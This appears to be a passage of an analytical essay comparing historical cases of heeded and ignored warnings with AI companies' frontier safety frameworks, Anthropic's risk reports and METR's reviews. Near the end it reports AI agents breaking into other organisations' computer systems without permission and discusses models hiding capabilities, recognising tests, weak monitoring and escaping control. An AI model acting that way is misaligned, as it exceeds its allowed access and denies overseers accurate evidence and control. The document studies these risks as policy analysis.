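In a chapter of the second volume, Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode examine why companies ignored warnings. Carrying on was profitable in virtually every case they reviewed, but they do not think greed explains everything. Managers find it painful to admit that their work may be hurting people, the culture around them discourages the admission, and scientific uncertainty gives them room to dispute the evidence or lobby against it. This explanation is more convincing than the agency's introduction to the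 volume, which attributes most of the historical harms to "irresponsible corporations". NASA, a public agency with no shareholders, treated its engineers' warnings much as Ethyl treated Henderson's.

Le Menestrel and Rode suggest an assurance bond as one remedy. A company would deposit money before introducing a risky technology and get it back only if the feared harm did not occur. This would give the company a financial reason to be careful and make it risk money on its belief that the technology is safe. The bond suits moderate harms better than catastrophes, which can cost more than a company can pay. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, far more than TEPCO could pay, and the state took control of the company in 2012.

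## Comparing the cases, and how far they apply to AI companies

People received clear warnings about lead, the shuttle's seals and the tsunami, just as they did about Mars, CFCs and recombinant DNA. The warnings they heeded were not obviously better than the ones they ignored. Side by side, the cases look like this:

| Case | Who decided | Cost of restraint | Substitute or workaround | Could anyone check the mechanism? | Who had to prove their case | Independent body | Rivalry | What kept caution going |
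|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rules, from 1964 | A few space agencies | Low | Sterilised spacecraft | In part | Mission planners | Weak, as NASA wrote most rules | Superpower race | Treaty, NASA's hold over partners |
| CFC sprays, 1978 | Two governments | Low | Cheaper propellants | Yes | Makers, in effect | Government agencies | Brands competed to drop CFCs | Law, lower prices |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About two dozen countries and the EC | Moderate | Expected soon | Yes, but cause of the hole unproven | Neither side clearly | Expert panels from 1988 | Trade limits on outsiders | Repeated tightening, a fund |
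| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few laboratories | Under a year's work | Safer experiments | In part | Researchers | Public funders | Academic, but all paused | Grant conditions |
| Bird flu experiments, from 2012 | A few laboratories, then the US government | A year, later whole projects | Disputed | Barely | Officials, later researchers | Review board planned in 2026 | Academic | Funding rules, politics |
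| Mirror life, from 2024 | A few laboratories and funders | Low so far | Mirror molecules made chemically | Not yet | Anyone who wants to build it | None with authority | Slight | Funders' pledges, a US funding ban |
| Igniting the air, 1942–46 | One project | A few calculations | None needed | Yes | The project's physicists | None | War, but no gain from ignition | The answer ended the worry |
| Colliders, 1999–2008 | Two laboratories | A safety study | None needed | Largely | The laboratories, by their own standard | None | Mild | Public questions |
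| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Physicists in several countries | Delayed credit | None | Yes | Those who wanted secrecy | None | Extreme | Wartime secrecy |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | A few companies | High | Alcohol, at a higher price | Slowly | Critics | None with power | Commercial | Nothing until the 1970s |
| Challenger, 1986 | NASA and a contractor | A day's delay | Warmer weather | Yes | Engineers who opposed launch | None in the launch decision | Pressure to fly often | Repeated waivers weakened it |
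| Fukushima, 2008–11 | A company and its regulator | High for a wall, low for watertight doors | Doors, spare generators | In part | Those who forecast the tsunami | Regulator tied to industry | Little | Nothing |

A case counts as a success here if people gave something up before anyone had shown the harm, whether or not the danger was real. The clearest successes are the Mars rules, the bans on CFC sprays and the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA work. The clearest failures are lead, Challenger and Fukushima. The physicists' calculations are hard to classify because the results never required anyone to stop.

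### What separates the successes from the failures

Caution failed in some cases even though there were few decision-makers. One agency and one contractor launched Challenger, and one company ran Fukushima under one regulator. A small group can reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it, but this doesn't help when the only party involved wants to go ahead. Good evidence doesn't explain where caution held either. Engineers had examined scorched O-rings from earlier shuttle flights before Challenger launched, whereas precautions were taken for Mars although nobody had seen an Earth microbe grow there.

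Restraint required little sacrifice in all three successes and would have cost the makers of leaded petrol a lot of money, so the size of the sacrifice clearly matters. But delaying the shuttle launch until a warmer day and installing watertight doors at Fukushima would also have required little sacrifice. In those two cases, the bigger obstacle was probably admitting that the existing shuttles and reactors might be unsafe. Lederberg, by contrast, raised his alarm about the Moon before anyone had a past decision to defend.

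Substitutes helped with the switch away from CFC sprays, but Midgley chose lead even though he had an alternative and had praised it in public. Rivalry undermined Szilárd's secrecy campaign, yet it sped up the switch away from CFCs because SC Johnson could advertise its caution to customers. The effect of rivalry depends on whether the careful party gains or loses by being careful.

The outcomes correspond most closely to which side had the burden of proof. In all three failures, the people asking for caution had to prove the danger. But the match is partly circular, because the side that has to prove its case has often already lost the argument. On the evening before Challenger's launch, managers shifted the burden without changing any rule.

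An outside body with the power to stop an activity is a more useful factor, because one can check whether it exists before knowing the outcome. NIH could withhold grants, and American agencies could ban spray cans. The Surgeon General had no power over petrol, and Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Mars rules are an exception, since NASA largely wrote them itself and took the lead in loosening them in 2026.

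Who gives the warning also matters. Lederberg and Berg were leading scientists with a stake in the research they wanted to restrain. Henderson, Boisjoly and Okamura could only advise people who wanted to go ahead. Molina and Rowland had no authority over CFC makers either, but consumers and regulators acted on their warnings.

Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, compare nuclear secrecy, biotechnology and forensic science, and conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough protection on its own. Their best example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the residents' panel on recombinant DNA called for a local biohazards committee and regular inspections, beyond what NIH required. The extra rules did not drive the work away, and the city became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Their history of the lie detector is less encouraging, because it shows that an independent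 body can restrain only the people under its authority. An American judge rejected the test's results as evidence in 1922, and courts have mostly kept them out since. But those rulings did not bind employers, and by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year.

### What twelve cases cannot settle

Eight yes-or-no factors can combine in 256 ways, and there are only 12 cases, so an irrelevant factor can easily look decisive. If such a factor is as likely to be present as absent, it has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating three successes from three failures (2/2⁶). With eight independent factors like this, the chance that at least one separates them perfectly is about 22 per cent (1 − (31/32)⁸). The real chance is probably higher, because anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended and has some freedom in how to describe it.

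Historians also tend to choose cases by their outcome. Warnings can be right or wrong, and people can heed or ignore them. Ignoring a correct warning may lead to a disaster, an inquiry and books about both, but almost nobody writes about the mistaken warnings that people ignored, although these may be the largest of the four groups. If nine in ten warnings are wrong, most people who ignore one will come to no harm, but we couldn't learn that from any number of histories like Fukushima's. Historians miss quiet successes too, such as when an engineer removes a danger by changing a drawing.

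For most of the successes, nobody knows what would have happened without the precautions. Ozone is the main exception, because chemists can calculate how much more of it would have been lost. Restraint can also have unintended effects. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that when papers on fission disappeared from an American journal, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed their government harder to take the subject seriously.

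Some of the caution never faced a real test. The Moon quarantine never had to contain a dangerous microbe, and the 1974 halt never cost a company any sales. Because these norms held only in easy conditions, they are weak evidence of how AI companies would act, given their powerful commercial reasons to go ahead.

### How often precaution is a false alarm

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for cases where precaution had protected people from imaginary dangers, as critics often argue it mostly does. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, and judged four of them to be genuine false alarms. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per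 cent, that the risk did not exist.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged some high mountain forests. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that regulators had never acted on, hazards that critics had defined too narrowly, and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

The four genuine false alarms were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return. In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which it believed could cause cancer. Regulators were also reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

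The most serious false alarm was swine flu. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, and doctors found a flu strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population of about 200 million. Some 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

But acting on even this alarm may have been reasonable. The vaccine programme had a budget of $135 million, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of that cost, the programme was worth its budget if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent (135/3,900). This calculation leaves out the vaccine's own harms and assumes it would have worked perfectly, but it shows why preparing for a danger that never appears is not necessarily a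 mistake.

The handling of the decision is easier to criticise. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials who discussed the idea during a break thought distribution would take too long, and the committee never properly debated it. A stockpile would have been a partial precaution, as watertight doors would have been at Fukushima.

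Four in 88 is not the rate at which precautions prove needless, because Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a few books and articles by people who thought regulators had overreacted. The sample therefore leaves out precautions that attracted no complaints. The share of false alarms also depends on the unsettled cases. It is about 12 per cent among the roughly 33 cases that were either real risks or false alarms, but it would be about 53 per cent if regulators had acted in all the unsettled cases and every one proved harmless.

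The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it requires strong evidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner noted that the main international cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. They excluded precautions that no government had imposed, which would rule out a voluntary halt like the one in 1974. They did not always apply this rule consistently, since they counted official reluctance to allow food irradiation but noted that an unofficial American halt on new nuclear plants would not qualify.

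Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" therefore goes further than the evidence. They published in a collection that openly favours precaution. Another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, portrays opponents of the precautionary principle mainly as vested interests and as scientists who will not acknowledge their own ignorance. However, a specialist journal on risk had published an earlier version, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). For the agency's first volume, the editors had also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, and received none they considered suitable. The study is good evidence that critics exaggerate their list of needless regulations, but it cannot show how often a new warning will turn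 out to be wrong.

### What restraint has cost

If people only ever forgo things of little value, past restraint says little about AI. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where the sacrifice was large. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three studies by a colleague, Jeffrey Heninger:

- Reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, a form of geoengineering, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented most research on it.
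- Safety regulation has made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build in the United States. In some countries, doing without them has cost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

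Korzekwa warns that many of these figures are rough. He attributes the restraint mainly to social norms, especially where regulators enforce them. Officials get blamed for approving something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. A drug company that infected volunteers against medical ethics might not have survived the scandal.

Norms among scientists can be fragile, though. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a prominent paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in about two years. Opponents also point out that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, while the research that might show it cannot go ahead. The same problem arises with mirror life.

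Korzekwa mainly doubts that companies could have captured much of the value of geoengineering. A cooler climate benefits everyone, so no company could collect trillions of dollars for it, and the financial incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. He expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, which would make AI harder to forgo.

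Another difficulty is that two of the three examples followed real harm. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, and opponents of nuclear power cite Fukushima. Economics also explains part of the nuclear case. Hansen and Tickner record that by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine, largely because of inflation, borrowing costs and weak demand. Only geoengineering clearly shows people giving up something valuable because of a harm they had not experienced, and even there the people who held back would not have been the main beneficiaries.

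### Looking for a precedent that fits AI

Some people have doubted that early work on AI risk could succeed, because it seemed to have few successful precedents. AI Impacts turned this doubt into six criteria for a comparable effort:

- The predicted event is unlike earlier problems.
- Leading scientists are not very concerned about it.
- The prediction is complicated.
- The response is useful for little else.
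- The people responding get little feedback on whether it is working.
- They start at least 15 years before they expect the event.

Only four cases fitted reasonably well. Three concerned Szilárd, and the fourth was H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic weapons decades before they existed. The fourth was doubtful, because Wells may simply have wanted to write a novel.

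The list may be short because people rarely attempt such efforts, so it does not show that they fail. The criteria fit AI companies in 2026 less well than they fitted AI safety research a decade earlier. Leading scientists and company heads now warn of the danger, many of them expect powerful systems well within 15 years, and companies get plenty of feedback from existing models, at least about smaller failures. That makes the companies more like the successes in the table, which respected scientists led. But some of the feedback may be misleading if future systems fail in ways that present ones cannot.

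In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) considers four precedents that people have proposed as models for AI: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks whether people agreed on the risks, how hard each technology was to develop, and whether governments could control something physical, such as uranium.

Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. For about two decades, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. Determined foreign users obtained it anyway, American companies lost business, and the weaker versions made for export left security holes that engineers were still finding years later. Vermeer warns against relying on controls over software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. If dangerous AI needs large amounts of specialised hardware, he thinks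 something closer to nuclear governance might work.

For AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer prefers the approach used in genetic engineering, in which researchers and public bodies agree on norms. He attributes the success of the 1974 halt to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions. The same approach later failed with a more powerful tool for editing genes. Scientists had called for a halt to editing human embryos that would become children, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited such embryos. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped it.

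AI companies are further from the conditions of 1974 than Vermeer's comparison implies. He lists private leadership of development as a similarity between AI and genetic engineering, but there were hardly any genetic engineering companies in 1974. He also notes that even many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it.

The nuclear comparison has attracted the most research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. These works commonly point out that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. They also list large differences, such as the leading role of private companies in AI, the difficulty of inspecting software, and the lack of agreement about the risks.

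Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and examples of what to avoid. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. History also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once considered equally bold ones.

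This is a better reason to study nuclear history than to adopt any policy drawn from it. If similarities show what to copy and differences show what to avoid, the comparison can never fail, and it cannot show that a proposal would work. Hatz acknowledges that nuclear history happened only once and cannot be rerun. A more basic problem for hazards nobody has experienced is that governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, when everyone had seen what the bomb could do. The years before 1945 are the better comparison, and Szilárd's efforts then had little success.

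The philosopher Toby Ord's work on Soviet spying at Los Alamos, which Hatz cites, does seem useful. Ord argues that AI developers should not put off safety research until they are close to a powerful system, because even with wartime secrecy, rivals would learn the main ideas and stay close behind, leaving little time to catch up on safety.

### Borrowing from reliability engineering

Engineers in established industries have proposed a more practical kind of transfer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, ask what AI safety frameworks could borrow from the methods used for aircraft flight controls. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) draws on experience in oil refining and chemicals, where engineers investigate near misses and calculate the probability of accidents. Some of the works in Hatz's review recommend placing the burden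 of proof on AI developers, as nuclear regulation does, by requiring them to show that they have kept risks below preset limits.

One objection is that these industries learn much faster than AI companies can learn about catastrophes. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a 2022 post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that carrier crews and hospital staff repeat similar tasks and soon find out when something has gone wrong. It suggests that tracking failures and auditing current practices might carry over, and that AI research may be more like designing a new aircraft than flying an existing one.

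The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this comparison in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a LessWrong post from February 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly whatever a capable person can. Byrnes was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2021 had called rejecting other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" clever people had ever made.

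Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm whose staff built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They first specified exactly what a device should do and in what conditions. They then built models that predicted its behaviour from the properties of its parts, and compared those predictions with measurements from many tests. The tests were useful mainly for showing what the models had missed, so passing them was not enough. The solar instrument worked on its first real use, although nobody could reproduce the full conditions on Earth.

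This shows that people can get something right without an earlier failure, but Byrnes doubts that AI developers can do the same. Suppose a company wants an AI that can found and run an innovative business. Nobody can write down what it should do in each situation, because the company wants it to find things that nobody has thought of. Byrnes argues that a list of prohibitions would not solve the problem, since a clever system may find loopholes in the wording, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will follow the spirit of the rules.

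He nevertheless considers these engineering practices the bare minimum. Once AI systems are numerous and capable enough to seize power permanently, they must behave well the first time they have the chance. In his view, gradual progress doesn't remove this problem, just as exploding a small atomic bomb would not have ruled out a larger one igniting the air.

Some readers replied that engineers could still achieve very high reliability on narrower tasks. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Another reader suggested running many copies of an AI so that the reliable ones could catch the few that misbehave. This would help if copies failed independently, but copies of one model are likely to share its faults.

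Byrnes's argument is persuasive for fully autonomous systems, where nobody has a model as good as the physicists' model of hot air. It applies less to the company building the AI. Managers can specify today who may stop a training run, how staff protect model weights, and which incidents staff must report. The established methods look more useful for these tasks than for proving that a future system will behave well, although a company could do all these tasks properly and still build something dangerous.

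### Why safety culture may be hard to build

Even suitable procedures achieve little if staff follow them mechanically. The AI policy researcher David Manheim gives several reasons to expect this at AI companies. People build a safety culture most easily when they agree on the risks, which AI researchers do not. People also pay more attention to dangers they see often or that threaten them personally, but most of the serious AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall mainly on others. Checklists and drills keep people alert to known hazards, but many AI hazards have no routine that staff could practise.

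Manheim also thinks the companies started with the wrong habits. Their researchers come from academic fields where few people considered the harm their work might do, and their managers often come from start-ups that value speed. Airlines and nuclear operators know that a serious accident can halt their business, whereas AI companies have had less reason to put safety before profit. Hiring people who do not care about safety makes the culture harder to change later.

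The historical cases support some of this. Carrier crews worked beside the aircraft that could kill them, while the managers who approved Challenger's launch were not aboard. The hospital that reported no serious safety events took nine years to reach that point, and it had frequent injuries to learn from. But NASA and TEPCO also knew that an accident could stop their work, so knowing this is not enough to make an institution cautious. Agreement about risks can also be dangerous, because March and colleagues found that sharing an account can stop people from noticing that it is wrong.

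Manheim proposes looking systematically for future risks, having people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and bringing in auditors. He expects audits to achieve little where staff do not already care about safety. He may be too pessimistic about auditors who can stop a project. The hospitals that installed hand-washing boxes did not have to change anyone's beliefs first, and an outside body could similarly make some careless actions impossible.

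### Putting institutions and resilience first

All these proposals assume that the main task is to make AI companies more careful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on the rest of society. They accept that AI will be transformative, but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and so to set the pace of change. Aligning AI with human intentions is only one of the defences they recommend. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They want it to become central, along with serious reform of existing institutions.

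Two of the three, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate, superintelligent species. If they are right, much of the danger will appear bit by bit, in hospitals, banks and government offices. People there could learn from small accidents before larger ones happen, as they have with most technologies, and would have less need for the rare kind of caution that comes before any harm.

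Resilience also suits hazards that nobody can describe in detail. Spare generators on high ground would have helped Fukushima in any flood, and an operator can buy them without first settling the exact probability of a disaster. This is an advantage over safety cases that depend on predicting how a future AI will behave.

Resilience is much less useful against harm that is sudden and permanent. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants pose about twice the danger of one, so limiting their number limits the risk, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Even strict regulation could fail if it let through one such system. The disagreement between Byrnes and Kapoor's group therefore depends largely on whether an AI system could do irreversible damage before institutions had time to respond. The historical cases cannot settle that question, because none of the earlier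 technologies could make its own plans.

Making society more resilient also requires caution from people who have not experienced the harm. A hospital or power company must spend money preparing for a failure that it has never had and that its managers understand less well than AI developers do. The planners Clarke studied, asked to prepare for nuclear war, wrote documents about delivering the post. Organisations preparing for AI accidents could write similarly unrealistic plans unless somebody makes them rehearse, for example by switching off the AI systems they depend on to see whether they can operate without them.

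## What AI companies have promised and what they have done

AI has already caused some harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare program that used patients' past treatment costs to judge who needed extra care. Black patients in the United States had cost less to treat for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission.

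The catastrophes that these companies warn about have not occurred anywhere, so they belong with alien microbes in the most novel grade of hazard. No AI system is known to have helped anyone kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, or to have permanently escaped human control.

The break-ins are precursors by the looser definition because they included some elements of a loss of control. An AI system exceeded its instructions and affected outsiders. In a lasting loss of control, the system would also have to survive people's efforts to shut it down. Nobody has a model of AI that can be used to calculate how close the break-ins came to that, as the NRC does for events at nuclear plants.

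### How a frontier safety framework works

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Six others had promised to publish one but had not, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

A framework is essentially a set of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it. Staff test new models against the threshold and must try to draw out each model's best performance, because a half-hearted test can miss a skill that an attacker would find. If a model crosses the threshold, the company is supposed to have safeguards ready before it releases the model or, in some cases, trains it further. These may include tighter security around the model's weights, filters that block dangerous requests, and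 evidence that the model will not act against its developers' intentions.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is unusually specific. A model crosses it if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from the company's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Most companies give hardly any numbers. For example, they write of "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help to a would-be attacker is meaningful.

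Company leaders usually make the final decision. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and the board and a separate trust received their reports. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision. Neither company gave a regulator or an outside auditor the power to stop a release.

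Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories, but a laboratory director usually knows which germ a sample contains and can look up its history before deciding how to contain it. An AI company finds out what a model can do only by training and testing it, and by then a model that may need containing already exists. People have also worked for decades in laboratories at the highest biosafety level, whereas Anthropic's policy of May 2025 did not yet define the security or the safeguards against misuse that its fourth level would require.

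### Promises that changed

Companies ought to revise these documents as they learn, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a revision reflects learning or a retreat from earlier commitments. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers with a statement that the company "may" do so.

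Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer too. One threshold had covered models that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling its historical pace, and the new version dropped the mention of doubling. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and it began to accept comparisons with competitors' models as justification for a release.

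Anthropic and OpenAI had similar clauses about competitors. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, one more such model adds little danger. That may be true of any single release, but if ten releases in turn each raise the risk by 10 per cent, the risk becomes about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰), even though each company can call its own increase small. NASA's managers normalised deviance in much the same way, by accepting one small departure from their standards after another.

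The most important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitments to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Those commitments were the part of its policy that most resembled a moratorium. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining at length why it thought the change was right. The explanation lets outsiders argue with the decision, which is much harder to do with the revisions xAI and Google DeepMind made.

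### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, a research organisation, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. Scores ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

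Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, a gap too small to be meaningful on a scale often scored in steps of 25. Google DeepMind scored 20 and xAI 16, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. The frameworks mostly cover dangers that somebody has already described, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, although an earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system had a median score of 6 per cent, partly because companies described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take.

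No company stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability. Experience with COSPAR's limit for Mars suggests that stating a limit would not settle much by itself, because estimates of the risk might differ by many powers of ten. But people could at least see if a company later raised its limit.

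The low scores for governance are the hardest to excuse. A company that copied the best practice would score 75 per cent, but the median company scored 20. Banks and nuclear operators have had internal auditors and risk committees for decades, so an AI company could adopt them without inventing anything. In risk analysis, even a company that combined the best practices would score only 39 per cent, which may mean that good methods do not exist yet.

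The scores rate only documents, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly, while a careless one could do well by writing good promises. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score so that readers could check it.

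### What the law now requires

Two laws have made frameworks more than voluntary statements. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose risks to society as a whole. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

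The Californian penalty gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, because a company that promises little has little to violate. The fine is also small for a company that can afford to train a leading model. The law's protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter more. It bars retaliation against employees with safety responsibilities who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

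Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for stricter federal rules. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that it would override so much state law that passing nothing might be as good.

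### Anthropic's risk reports

Besides publishing a framework, Anthropic has set out its reasons for thinking that its models are safe enough. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low.

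In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. If it had missed such misalignment, its safeguards would be the last defence, and the company thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

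One of these layers relies on experience with earlier models. That experience may not apply to a larger model, just as a rocket maker's safety record may not apply if it enlarges its engine before every launch. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem by listing the possibility that capabilities or behaviour will change suddenly as models grow. It also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

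Engineers in older industries call this kind of document a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) complains that AI researchers use the term but have adopted little of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests are only part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI mostly rely on testers having found nothing wrong with the finished model. The paper warns that this can lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made.

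This criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's report, because the report also examines how the company trained the models. But Anthropic concludes only that its training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced the hidden misalignment it is worried about.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic invited METR to review its arguments that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them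 think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The conclusion is reassuring about July 2026 but much less so about later models, because a company cannot rely for long on the limits of its models while it works to remove those limits. If METR is right that safety now comes mostly from the models' limited capabilities, Anthropic will need better evidence about its models' aims, or better safeguards, before that stops being true.

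The October review was fairly light. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. On 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access").

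METR has also examined whether AI might speed up AI research dangerously. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on this risk in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its policy's threshold for automated research between the two reports. Such a change may be justified, but a company that changes a threshold when its models are close to it needs to explain the change especially well.

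METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and American physicists had a similar one for withholding their fission results in 1940. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, so outsiders' confidence in the assessment depends largely on whether they trust METR.

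Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

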